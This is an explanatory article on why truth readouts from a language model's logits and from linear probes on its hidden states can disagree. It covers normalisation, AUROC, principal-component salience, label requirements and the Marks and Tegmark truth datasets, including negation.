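# Reading truth from a language model's logits and from its hidden states: why the two can disagree

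## Two ways to read truth from a language model

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. It learns to do this from very large amounts of writing, and it picks up many facts in the process. Researchers have looked for ways to use the model to tell whether a statement such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is true. One way is to ask the model and compare the scores it gives to the answers "True" and "False". The other is to examine its hidden states, the vectors of numbers it computes on the way to an answer.

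The two ways often disagree. Suppose a researcher asks a model about several hundred statements, half of them true, and the true ones mostly get higher scores. When the researcher plots the hidden states for those statements in two dimensions, the true and false points are mixed together in a single cloud. This looks paradoxical, because if the model computed its scores from these hidden states, they must contain the information that separates the statements. Roughly, the plot shows the directions in which hidden states vary most, while the scores depend on one particular direction that may account for very little of the variation.

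### From a statement to a score

Suppose the input is the Chicago statement followed by the words "This statement is:". Nearly all current language models are transformers, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out the usual steps. The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. In the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, this vector has 768 numbers; in larger models it has several thousand. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to the vector at every token position: the output of an attention step, which brings in information from earlier positions, and the output of a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026),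 slightly simplified:

h(l) = h(l−1) + attention(l) + feedforward(l)

Here h(l) is the hidden state after layer l at one position. A model with 40 layers that reads a dozen tokens produces 480 of these, so anyone who wants to read truth from a hidden state has to choose one. To do this, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran Meta's LLaMA-2-13B on a true statement about Toronto, copied one hidden state at a time into a run on the false statement about Chicago, and recorded how far the output moved towards "TRUE". Copying had a marked effect at the end of the statement, and they chose the full stop at layer 15. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object to the general practice of reading the last token, because the signal may arise at the word that makes the statement true or false (here "Canada") and may not last until the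 full stop.

After the last layer the model normalises the hidden state at the final position. In the common design that *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) describes, this means dividing the vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplying each coordinate by a learned constant. The model then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token v a raw score, its logit:

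logit(v) = h · u(v)

where h is the normalised hidden state and u(v) the row for v. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

P(v) = exp(logit(v)) / Σ exp(logit(w)), summing over all tokens w

In a two-dimensional example with the hidden state (2, 1), the row (1, 0) for "True" gives a logit of 2, and the row (0.5, 0.5) for "False" gives a logit of 1.5. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) stress in *Learning to Read Out* that training changes the rows as well as the hidden states, so a change in a logit during training can come from either.

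### Reading the output

The simplest output readout is the logit difference:

s = logit(True) − logit(False) = h · (u(True) − u(False))

In the toy case, the TRUE logit minus the FALSE logit is 0.5, a slight lean towards true. Marks and Tegmark use log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE), which gives the same number because the two probabilities share a denominator that cancels.

Another readout needs no true-or-false question. It takes the probability that the model would produce a given answer a, made up of n tokens, to a question q:

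P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁ … aₙ₋₁)

Each factor in the product is at most one, so long answers tend to score low. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) therefore also tests a length-normalised form, the n-th root of the product. A more serious problem is that probable text is not always true. LLaMA-2-70B gave "France" as the most likely country name after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark found that the log probability of statements about cities' locations had a correlation of 0.85 with their truth, but −0.63 when "not" was inserted into the same statements.

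P(True) avoids some of this by asking for a verdict. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, show the model a question and a proposed answer, ask whether the proposed answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False", and record the probability of "(A)". With newer models, Gekhman and colleagues found P(True) better than both forms of P(a | q) in all twelve combinations of model and question type that they tried. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, use a variant that keeps only the tokens for true and false and rescales their probabilities to add up to one:

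P(True) = P("true") / (P("true") + P("false")) = σ(s)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function. For the toy case this gives 0.62. It follows that the rescaled P(True) and the logit difference, taken from the same prompt and the same two tokens, always put statements in the same order.

None of the output readouts requires a labelled training set, but many studies still use some labels by putting a few solved examples in the prompt. Haller and colleagues use six, and Kadavath and colleagues use up to twenty.

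### Reading the hidden states

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as its input:

p(true | h) = σ(w · h + b)

To train one, a researcher runs the model on statements already marked true or false, saves the hidden states, and adjusts the weights w and the constant b until true items score high and false ones low. The language model's own weights don't change. Training sets usually have hundreds or thousands of items. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, with correct and incorrect answers to each. Gekhman and colleagues set aside about 2,000 questions for training.

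Labelled centroids need labels but no fitting. Write μ⁺ for the average hidden state of the true items and μ⁻ for that of the false ones. Then

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, and the score of a new item is θ · h

The vector θ is the most direct estimate of a truth direction, a direction along which true and false statements differ on average. Marks and Tegmark score new items from the same dataset with θ · Σ⁻¹h instead, where Σ is the covariance of the hidden states around their own class averages. This gives less weight to directions in which items of the same class vary a lot. Cho and colleagues assign h to the class with the nearer centroid, which also divides the space with a flat boundary. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares four kinds of probe. The two fitted linear probes did best, and centroids did reasonably well. A small neural network did worse than the linear probes, so a more flexible probe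 does not guarantee a better reading.

Unlabelled clusters are what remains when the labels go. The k-means method with two groups looks for centres c₁ and c₂ that make the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre as small as possible:

minimise Σᵢ min(‖hᵢ − c₁‖², ‖hᵢ − c₂‖²)

The plots usually come from principal component analysis, which finds the direction v of length one along which v · h has the greatest variance, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. The plot shows the first two. Finding groups this way requires no labels, but you need at least one labelled item to tell which group is the true one, and more to check that the groups concern truth, since they may reflect something else. When Marks and Tegmark plotted statements comparing two numbers, the hidden states of the small LLaMA-2-7B grouped by surface features such as whether the word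 "eighty" appeared. Contrast pairs, which present the same statement once as true and once as false, are meant to cancel such features.

### Measuring how good a readout is

Comparisons between readouts mostly use AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true item scores above a randomly chosen false one. Suppose two true statements have logit differences of 3 and 0.5, and two false ones have 1 and −2. The true statement scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs (all except 0.5 against 1), so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. A value well below 0.5 is also informative, because it means the readout tends to rank false items above true ones.

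AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If we add 4 to each of the four scores, they all become positive, so a rule that calls positive scores "true" gets two statements right instead of three, but the AUROC is still 0.75. Real models have offsets like this. For example, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct answered "false" far too often when prompted. A model's output can therefore have low accuracy even if it orders statements fairly well, which is one reason to be careful when comparing accuracy from one study with AUROC from another.

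A readout is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the statements are true. For example, about 70% of the statements given a probability of 70% should be true. To measure calibration, Kadavath and colleagues sort predictions into ten bins of equal count and average the gap between the mean probability and the observed frequency in each. A readout can have a good AUROC and poor calibration. Dividing the four original scores by ten keeps their order, and therefore the AUROC, but narrows the range of probabilities from 0.12–0.95 to 0.45–0.57. The logistic function turns any probe score into a number between 0 and 1, but Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that this does not make it a calibrated probability. A value of 0.5 may mean that the model has no firm information about the statement or that the probe is bad.

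AUROC can also show how much a probe depends on labels. For centroids on GPT-2, Cho and colleagues report 0.60 from 5 labels, 0.69 from 25 and 0.76 from 100. The 25-label figure is 90% of what the full dataset gives. On the larger Qwen2-7B with 400 labels, centroids reached 0.907 and a trained probe 0.894, presumably because an average is easier to estimate than a boundary. Label-free features of the hidden states reached only 0.51 to 0.62 on the same kind of material. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) acknowledged in *Cognitive Dissonance* that comparing a probe with an output readout is somewhat uneven, because the probe has had many labelled examples of the task and the prompted model may have had none. The difference hardly matters on easy material. For simple true-or-false statements and Llama 3.1 8B, Haller and colleagues got an AUROC of at least 0.96 from each of a linear probe, a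 non-linear probe and P(True).

### Three different targets

"Truthfulness" in this literature can mean that a given statement is true, that an answer the model has produced is correct, or that the model will correctly answer a question it has not yet answered. If a model usually gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, a perfect measure of statement truth should score "The capital of Australia is Canberra" high, a perfect measure of answer correctness should score the model's answer "Sydney" low, and a perfect forecast of the model's success should also be low. A probe trained to measure one of these may therefore do badly at measuring another without being flawed.

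A statement's truth label depends on the world, so it is the same for every model. Marks and Tegmark use only declarative sentences and do not count "What country is Paris in? France" as having a truth value. The label may not reflect what a model has stored. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau has no basis for classifying it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad add a class of statements about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which are neither true nor false. A probe with only true and false classes tends to assign these statements confidently to one or the other.

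When the target is whether the model's own answer is correct, the labels differ from model to model, and the task may well be harder. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's samples tend to lie close to its own boundary between valid and invalid answers. In their tests, the samples of smaller models were easier for models of all sizes to sort into right and wrong. Even a good score has limited meaning, because a model can recognise a wrong answer without having the right one, as Gekhman and colleagues note.

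Kadavath and colleagues trained an extra output on top of a language model to predict, from the question alone, the probability that the model would answer correctly. They call this probability P(IK), for "I know". They drew 30 answers to each question, and if 20 were correct, the training target was two thirds. The prediction may reflect how hard a question is in general rather than what the particular model knows. They tested this with two models of similar ability and different training data, and each model was only somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. Lucky guesses are also a problem, because a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three times in four if it picks integers at random.

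### Limits of probing

A probe can extract information from the hidden states even if the model doesn't use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the example of information left over from earlier processing that no later step reads. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) called the meaning of a good probe score "less obvious" than the popularity of probing suggests. A study by He and colleagues found a clear case early in training, though it tested grammar rather than truth. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a model should continue with "are", not "is". At step 512 of training, a probe on the hidden states of Pythia-6.9B told singular from plural subjects almost perfectly, while the model's output picked the correct verb form no more often than chance.

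A large probe can also learn the task from its training labels instead of reading the answer from the hidden states. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) discusses this worry, which is part of the case for linear probes. To guard against it, He and colleagues train probes on shuffled labels and on random numbers. Showing that the model uses a direction requires changing the hidden states along it. When Cho and colleagues pushed the hidden states of Qwen2-7B along their probe's direction, from strongly negative to strongly positive, the model's error rate on TruthfulQA fell from 0.61 to 0.52. Random directions changed it by less than one percentage point.

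A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, either. The information may be at another layer or token, or in a form that no linear boundary can separate. There may also be too few labels to train the probe well. Using the same number of labels on GPT-2, Cho and colleagues got 0.76 from a probe restricted to three well-chosen dimensions and 0.62 from one with 32. Or the probe may have learned the wrong direction for the data it is tested on. Their TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, another collection of correct and incorrect answers, while new probes trained on HaluEval scored 0.99 along a direction almost perpendicular to the old one.

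## Why logits can separate statements whose hidden states do not cluster

If a model's logits separate true statements from false ones, some direction in the last hidden states must separate them too, because the model computes each logit as a linear function of those states. If a plot of these states shows no clusters, truth has low salience there, meaning it accounts for little of the variation among the statements.

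### The logit difference as a direction

The logit formulas so far used h for the normalised hidden state. From here on, h is the hidden state that leaves the last layer and z is the same state after normalisation. In RMS normalisation, which the Llama and Qwen models use,

z = γ ⊙ h / rms(h), with rms(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²) / d)

Here d is the number of coordinates, γ is a vector of learned constants, and ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. Putting this into the logit difference gives

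s = (u(True) − u(False)) · (γ ⊙ h) / rms(h) = w · h / rms(h), where w = γ ⊙ (u(True) − u(False))

The vector w is the same for every statement. The divisor rms(h) varies, but it is always positive, so s is positive exactly when w · h is positive. Whether the model prefers "True" or "False" therefore depends only on which side of a flat boundary h is on. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) gives the relation in terms of z, in which it is exactly linear, and notes that the log probability of a single token is not linear in z because it includes the softmax denominator.

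The size of s is not linear in h. In the earlier toy case, with γ = (1, 1), w = (0.5, −0.5). The state (4, 2) has w · h = 1 and a logit difference of 0.32. The state (2, 0.5) has a smaller w · h, 0.75, but a larger logit difference, 0.51, because its rms is less than half as large. AUROC depends on order, so w · h and s can have different AUROCs. However, s is exactly linear in z, so its AUROC equals that of a linear probe on z with weights u(True) − u(False).

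This matters when zero is a bad threshold for s, as it is for a model that answers "false" too often. The rule s > c is the same as w · h > c × rms(h), whose boundary is curved in h but flat in z. In an extreme case, the states may not be linearly separable before normalisation. Suppose two true statements have the states (0.2, 1) and (−0.2, 1), and two false ones have (3, 1) and (−3, 1). The true ones lie between the false ones, so no straight line separates the classes. After we divide each vector by its length, the second coordinate is 0.98 for the true statements and 0.32 for the false ones, so a threshold on that coordinate separates them.

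Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, found this effect in a one-layer transformer that they trained on artificial facts. Before normalisation, a linear classifier did no better than always guessing the more common class, but after normalisation it separated true from false sequences. They don't expect large models to work in exactly this way. When comparing a probe with the logits, it is still better to train the probe on z, as He and colleagues do, so that both readouts have the same input.

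With 4,096 coordinates and 500 statements, some direction will almost always separate the statements under any labels, even random ones, so the existence of such a direction is unremarkable. The logit result is stronger evidence because w comes from the model's weights and was not fitted to the labels. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) makes a similar point about the logit lens, a method that applies the final normalisation and unembedding to the hidden state of an earlier layer. A good logit-lens reading is stronger evidence than a good probe score, but a poor reading does not show that the answer cannot be decoded.

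The guarantee also covers only the last layer and the last token, with the prompt that produced the logits. Many plots of hidden states use a different layer, token or prompt. For instance, Marks and Tegmark plotted states from a middle layer at the full stop, without any question about truth in the prompt. Even if the logits separate true statements from false ones, there may be no direction that separates them in those states.

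### Layer normalisation and longer answers

Some models, including the Pythia family, use LayerNorm instead. It subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies by γ and adds a learned vector β. The logit difference becomes

s = w′ · h / sd(h) + b, with b = (u(True) − u(False)) · β

where w′ is w with its own mean subtracted from every coordinate. The constant b is the same for all statements. If it isn't zero, the boundary s = 0 is curved in h, but it is still flat in z. So the main conclusion survives, provided that we look at the normalised state.

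Answers of several tokens are a bigger change. The softmax denominator cancels only if the model scores both answers from the same hidden state, which is the condition in the derivation that *MetaSteer* (2026) gives. "True" and "False" meet it if each is one token. For a longer answer a to a question q,

log P(a | q) = Σᵢ [zᵢ · u(aᵢ) − log Z(zᵢ)]

where Z is the softmax denominator and zᵢ is the state after the model has read the question and the first i − 1 tokens of the answer. Two different answers share the first state, but after their first differing token they have different states and different denominators. No single direction then gives the comparison. "New York" against "New Delhi" is an exception if each word is one token: the first factors are identical, and the model scores the second words from the same state. In general, though, a model can give correct long answers higher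 probabilities without any one hidden state containing a direction that separates them from wrong ones.

A smaller departure from linearity comes from adding up the probabilities of several spellings, such as "True", "true" and "TRUE", before comparing, because the log of a sum isn't linear in z. This departure is slight if one spelling has nearly all the probability.

### A worked example

Suppose the normalised states of many statements vary along two perpendicular axes, one for topic and one for truth. Along the topic axis, they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. Along the truth axis, true statements have a mean of 1 and false ones a mean of −1, and each class has a standard deviation of 0.5. Half the statements are true, and topic is unrelated to truth.

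The variance is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25 along the truth axis and 100 along the topic axis, so truth accounts for 1.25 / 101.25, or about 1.2%, of the total. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports a similar share in a real model, 1.01% for simple sums in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Principal component analysis picks the topic axis first. With only two axes, the second component would be truth, and an attentive reader might notice two bands in the plot. But a real hidden state has thousands of coordinates. If we add an axis for wording with a standard deviation of 5, the usual two-dimensional plot shows topic and wording but not truth. Even with the original two axes, k-means divides the statements by topic rather than truth, because it minimizes the average squared distance to the nearest centre. A split by topic gives 37.6, while a split by truth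 gives about 100.

The truth axis nevertheless separates the classes almost perfectly. For two normal distributions with the same spread,

AUROC = Φ(gap / (σ√2))

where the gap is the distance between the class means, σ is the standard deviation within a class, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. Here that is Φ(2 / 0.707) = 0.998. If u(True) − u(False) points along the truth axis, the logit readout has this AUROC without using a single label.

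Whether truth shows up in a plot thus depends on what else varies in the dataset. In the example, truth would become the first component if the standard deviation of topic fell below about 1.1. Marks and Tegmark restricted their number comparisons to values between fifty-one and ninety-nine because the size of the numbers dominated the leading components when they included small numbers. For longer sentences, *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) attributes the overlap in its plots to variation in vocabulary and syntax.

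Measures of cluster quality have the same weakness. The separation ratio, for example, divides the distance between the labelled centroids by the average spread within a class, and in the worked example it is only about 0.2. Real models can also have a low ratio even when one direction separates true statements from false ones well. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-1.5B, one direction encoded truth for facts the model had learned, yet the separation ratios in three dimensions were between 0.48 and 0.55, and distinct clusters did not form.

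If the questions are harder, so that the class means move to 0.2 and −0.2, the AUROC along the truth axis falls to 0.71 and the best threshold classifies 66% of statements correctly. Even a plot along that axis would show no clusters. Two equally common normal distributions with the same spread produce two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart, and here they are 0.8 apart. A separation of two standard deviations gives an AUROC of 0.92, so under these assumptions a readout can score that high while a histogram of its scores has a single peak. The absence of visible clusters is therefore very weak evidence that hidden states fail to separate true from false statements on questions near the limit of a model's ability, where AUROCs are usually well below 0.92.

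The direction is also hard to find from a few labels. If a researcher estimates it by subtracting the average state of 50 false easy statements from that of 50 true ones, the two samples will differ somewhat in topic by chance. This error is typically 10 × √(2/50) = 2, which is as large as the true gap along the truth axis, so the estimated direction is tilted halfway towards topic. Along that direction, the average scores of true and false statements differ by 4, with a standard deviation of about 20, which gives an AUROC of only 0.56. For the hard questions, the same error leaves an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Reaching 0.95 on the easy statements by this method would take roughly 10,000 labels per class.

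The first of two remedies is the covariance correction that Marks and Tegmark use. In the example, it divides the topic part of the estimate by 100 and the truth part by 0.25, which brings the AUROC back to 0.998. Marks and Tegmark prove that a logistic probe with unlimited data finds the corrected direction if the two classes are normally distributed with equal covariance. But the covariance matrix of a 4,096-dimensional state has over eight million distinct entries, which 100 statements can't determine, so in practice a researcher has to approximate it.

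The other remedy is to choose one true and one false labelled statement for each topic, so that the topic error cancels. Cho and colleagues had correct and incorrect answers to the same questions, which may partly explain why their centroids worked with so few labels.

### Large changes that do not matter and small ones that do

The gap between variance and importance also appears when researchers alter the state directly. If an intervention changes z by Δz, the logit difference changes by

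Δs = ‖Δz‖ × ‖v‖ × cos(Δz, v), where v = u(True) − u(False)

A large change to the hidden state has no effect on the logit difference if it is at right angles to v, while a small change along v can reverse the answer. Chlenski and colleagues deleted sentences one at a time from yes-or-no questions about a passage and compared the effects across models. The size of the change in one open model's hidden state explained a median of 6.5% of the variation in how far another open model's logit difference moved, while the change's alignment with v explained 25%. Both shares are low because the models often relied on different sentences.

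*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) tested ten models by changing the final hidden state along the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least. These changes moved the logits less than random changes of the same length when all tokens counted equally, but they altered the predicted probabilities several times as much. This happens because the few leading candidates, such as "cup" and "glass" after "She poured the milk into the", differ considerably along these directions, while the vocabulary as a whole does not. The effect was far weaker along the directions in which hidden states vary most. The tests used ordinary text and code, so they don't show where truth is represented, but they do show that we can't judge how much a direction matters to the prediction by how much hidden states vary along it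 or how far it moves the logits overall.

### When a probe does worse than the output

A linear probe on z can have any threshold and any weights, including u(True) − u(False). The best possible linear probe therefore classifies statements at least as accurately as the logit readout.

A trained probe has no such guarantee, because training finds the best weights for its labelled examples. In the comments on the March 2023 blog post *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, one reader argued that a linear combination of trained probes should never beat a single trained probe, since training would already have found that combination. Another replied that it often will on the test set, because averaging cancels some of the errors. Both are right, because the first argument concerns the optimum on the training data and the second concerns new data.

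When a trained probe does worse than the logits, too few labels is the first explanation to check. In the worked example, that alone made the centroid direction fail. A simple check is to plot the probe's score against the number of labels. If the score is still rising at the largest number, the comparison reflects the training set as much as the model. Another check is to give the probe the logit difference as an extra input, so that it has less to learn from the labels.

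If more labels don't help, the two readouts may be using different states. A probe at a middle layer or at the full stop can do worse than the logits because the model finishes computing the judgement later. The remaining common cause is a test set that differs from the training set. The best weights for city locations may work poorly for company headquarters, so the logits can do better on companies even though a probe trained on companies would match them. An AUROC well below 0.5 is strong evidence of this. None of these outcomes contradicts the linear relation, which only applies to the logits and the best probe for the same state and the same kind of statement.

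### Explanations of weak separation

The relation also doesn't explain why a particular set of hidden states separates poorly. At least five explanations are possible, and they predict different results.

The hidden states may not cluster because the model doesn't know the answers. We can rule this out if its logits separate the same statements well. If they don't, it helps to sort the statements by an independent sign of knowledge, such as whether the model repeatedly answers a matching open question correctly, because an average score can hide a mixture of known and unknown statements. In the worked example, the AUROC is 0.71 if every statement carries a weak signal, but also if about 29% of statements carry the full signal of the easy questions and the rest carry none. In the second case, the known statements alone would separate almost perfectly. The case for ignorance is strongest when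 the AUROCs of the output and of well-trained probes at every layer all stay near 0.5.

The hidden states may encode truth, but less prominently than features such as topic and wording. If so, a probe trained with labels should succeed on the same states where k-means fails, and clusters should be easier to find when the researcher holds topic and wording fixed. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* describes a case in GPT-J, an early open model. Adding a phrase such as "That's right!" after the answer greatly reduced an unlabelled method's performance at the last layer but did not hurt logistic regression trained with labels, so the information was still linearly available.

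*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) reports a similar contrast in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. Correct and incorrect options in multiple-choice questions separated in plots of the middle layers, but probes trained on labels still performed well through the final layers. A successful probe still needs controls. Besides shuffling the labels, He and colleagues train the same kind of probe on the states of the untrained model and on a list of which tokens the prompt contains. If either of these two probes does as well as the original, the original's success does not depend on anything the model learned.

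The researcher may have looked at the wrong layer or token. To check this, they can train a probe at each combination of layer and token, choose the best on one set of statements, and report its score on another. The separate set is needed because the best of several hundred scores is partly luck. Choosing a layer by the separation ratio is risky. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) found that on several datasets the ratio peaked in very early layers, where it mostly reflected which tokens were present.

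The choice of token to probe can matter even more than the choice of layer. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tried to predict the final multiple-choice answer DeepSeek-R1 would give, correct or not, from its hidden states while it was still reasoning. A linear probe on single tokens predicted that answer 32% of the time, and a probe that combined information from many tokens predicted it 88% of the time. Wong and colleagues found that different tokens carry different parts of the decision. Just after the last option, probes could read which option the model had chosen, but they could read the letter it would print only near the point where it had to answer. When the researchers shuffled the letters, a probe for the letter failed at the earlier position and a probe for the chosen option failed at the later one.

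Different kinds of statement may have different truth directions, and pooling them can then hide a strong signal. Suppose true statements of one kind lie at 1 and false ones at −1, while a second, equally common kind has the signs reversed. The average of all true statements is then 0, and so is the average of all false ones. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem that when the class averages are equal, as they are here, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than a constant one. Within each kind, though, true and false statements are easy to separate. One can test for this by training a probe on each kind and trying it on every other. High scores within kinds and low scores between them would support this explanation. Poulis and colleagues found an almost exact reversal in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France"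 had an AUROC near 0 on statements with "not". The reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

Finally, the model may compute the judgement only when prompted for it. In these models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a question placed after a statement can't change any hidden state within the statement. A plot of the hidden states at the statement's full stop would miss a judgement that the model forms later, at the words "This statement is:". To test this, a researcher can run the same statements with and without the question and train a separate probe for each version. If only the version with the question yields a good probe, the result supports this explanation.

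Using one probe for both versions would not settle the matter, because asking about truth can also change the truth direction, as Poulis and colleagues found for simple facts. To separate the effect of the question from the effect of extra words, they included control prompts of the same length, one beginning with the meaningless phrase "Green table running bright". Comparing logits from a prompt that asks about truth with hidden states from one that doesn't changes both the readout and the task.

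## Simple factual statements: where clusters appear and where they vanish

Marks and Tegmark provide the clearest case of true and false statements forming visible clusters, using data in which little varies apart from truth. In their dataset on cities, all 1,496 statements follow the template "The city of [city] is in [country]", with one true and one false statement for each city. They drew the false countries with the same frequencies as the true ones, so a statement ending in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other. Another 354 statements translate Spanish words, for example "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" (it means "chair"). Two sets of 1,980 statements each compare numbers, one using "larger" and the other "smaller". They chose easy statements because they wanted to study how models represent truth rather than how much they know.

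### Clusters in clean data

Marks and Tegmark ran the statements through LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and plotted the hidden states at the full stop on the first two principal components. In the two larger models, true and false statements fell into separate groups. In the 13B model, these groups were absent in the earliest layers and emerged quickly in slightly later ones. When they plotted the hidden states at the last word instead of the full stop, statements sometimes grouped by that word, with all those ending in "China" together.

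These plots also show features other than truth. In the interactive charts that Marks and Tegmark published alongside the paper, which use the original LLaMA-13B, one axis of the "larger than" plot separates true from false and another seems to follow the difference between the two numbers. True and false statements separate as well for close comparisons, such as fifty-eight against sixty-one, as for easy ones. The plot of statements that join two claims about cities with "and" has an extra cluster, which seems to contain the statements that name the same country twice. For "smaller than", the separation looks weak in two dimensions and better in three, so a plot of two components can miss part of the truth signal even in data this clean.

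### Transfer, scale and prompting

To check whether the clusters reflected something peculiar to each dataset, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on one dataset and tested them on the others. On the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on both kinds of number comparison classified over 95% of the Spanish translations correctly, regardless of the training method. Number comparisons and translations share almost no vocabulary or subject matter, so the probes probably picked up truth or something close to it.

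Transfer was worse in the 7B model, and plots of "larger than" and "smaller than" statements together may explain why. The 7B model showed only the surface groupings described earlier. The 13B model separated true from false statements in both sets, but in opposite directions, while the 70B model separated them in the same direction. A feature like "the first number is bigger" would produce the 13B pattern, since it correlates with truth in one set and with falsehood in the other. Such a feature is useless to a probe trained on both sets, which may be why training on both improved transfer even to unrelated topics.

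They also tested whether the model's output depends on these directions. They added a probe's direction to the hidden states of false translations and measured how far the model's verdict moved. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model called them "TRUE" as confidently as it did real translations. In the 13B model, the direction from the average hidden state of false statements to that of true ones, computed on statements about cities and their negations, scored 0.85, and 0.97 in the reverse test on true statements. Logistic regression on the same data scored 0.33 and 0.52, even though the two probes classified translations about equally well. The likely reason is that logistic regression tilts its direction away from other features that overlap with truth, which helps it classify but moves it away from the direction the model mainly uses.

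The probes outperformed prompting. Marks and Tegmark put solved examples in the prompt, tried different numbers and selections of examples, and set the threshold so that half the statements counted as true. They still called prompting "a surprisingly weak baseline" and left it out of the main comparison. That finding is specific to the models of 2023. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 97% of plain statements and 94% of negated ones correctly when simply asked, across six topics, including cities and translations.

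### True or merely likely

The clusters might also reflect how probable a sentence is. Marks and Tegmark found that log probability correlates positively with truth in the plain translation statements (0.95) and negatively in the negated ones (−0.89), the same pattern as in the city statements.

As a control, Marks and Tegmark took 10,000 passages of nonfactual text and ended each with either the most probable next token or the hundredth most probable. Probes trained to tell these endings apart did well on plain translations but worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be improbable, so probability alone doesn't explain the transfer results. However, the centroid direction from this control text moved the 13B model's verdicts on translations by 0.70 and 0.54 on the scale above, more than logistic regression on real facts did. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the high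 correlation for translations may be responsible, but they list the effect as unexplained. The control also can't separate truth from common belief, because every statement in the main datasets is uncontroversial.

### Where the clusters vanish

The same method produces much less distinct clusters on datasets that other researchers assembled. One has 1,200 claims about companies, such as "ArcelorMittal has headquarters in Luxembourg". Another has 4,450 assorted claims that GPT-3 wrote and people labelled, including "Rabbits can partially digest memories". Marks and Tegmark explain that the company claims use three sentence templates, and that the top two components mostly encode which template a statement uses. The assorted claims differ in almost every way, and Marks and Tegmark were surprised to see any separation between true and false ones. Some of the blur may also come from disputable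 labels, such as marking "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable" as true.

The truth signal is still present in these hidden states. When Marks and Tegmark plotted the mixed collections on the two components they had found for cities, the true and false statements separated again. Finding those components took no true/false labels, but it did require a dataset built so that truth would dominate, which partly substitutes for labels.

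The same contrast appears in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* used one prompt for all its readings, had the model judge each statement, and examined the hidden state just before the answer. For cities, the true and false groups began to separate at layer 8 and stayed distinct through the last layer. For the assorted claims and CounterFact, a large set of factual-recall statements, the groups overlapped at every layer. Yet the model judged about 76% of the assorted claims and 75% of the CounterFact statements correctly. A probe trained only on simple statements and their negations reached 86% accuracy at layer 16, averaged over 14 other kinds of statement. Twelve of the 14 consist of simple claims joined by "and" or "or", so the probe's accuracy on the assorted claims and CounterFact alone may well be lower.

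If no threshold on the logit difference would do much better than 75%, and the scores are normally distributed as in the worked example, the class averages are only about 1.35 standard deviations apart. That is too close to produce two peaks, even in a histogram of the logit difference itself.

### Negation adds a second direction

Mixing topics and templates is one reason true and false statements overlap when pooled. Another is that the direction separating true from false can differ between statements. When Marks and Tegmark plotted LLaMA-2-13B's hidden states for statements about cities together with those for their negations, the true-false directions of the two sets were opposite in early layers, perpendicular around layer 12, and aligned in later layers.

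Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this with two directions. They approximate the hidden state of a statement as

h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is the average for the statement's dataset, τ is +1 for true and −1 for false, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. If the two are at right angles and have lengths a and b, four statements about Paris have these positions relative to their dataset averages:

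| Statement | Truth | Along t_G | Along t_P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | +a | +b |
| Paris is in Japan | false | −a | −b |
| Paris is not in Japan | true | +a | −b |
| Paris is not in France | false | −a | +b |

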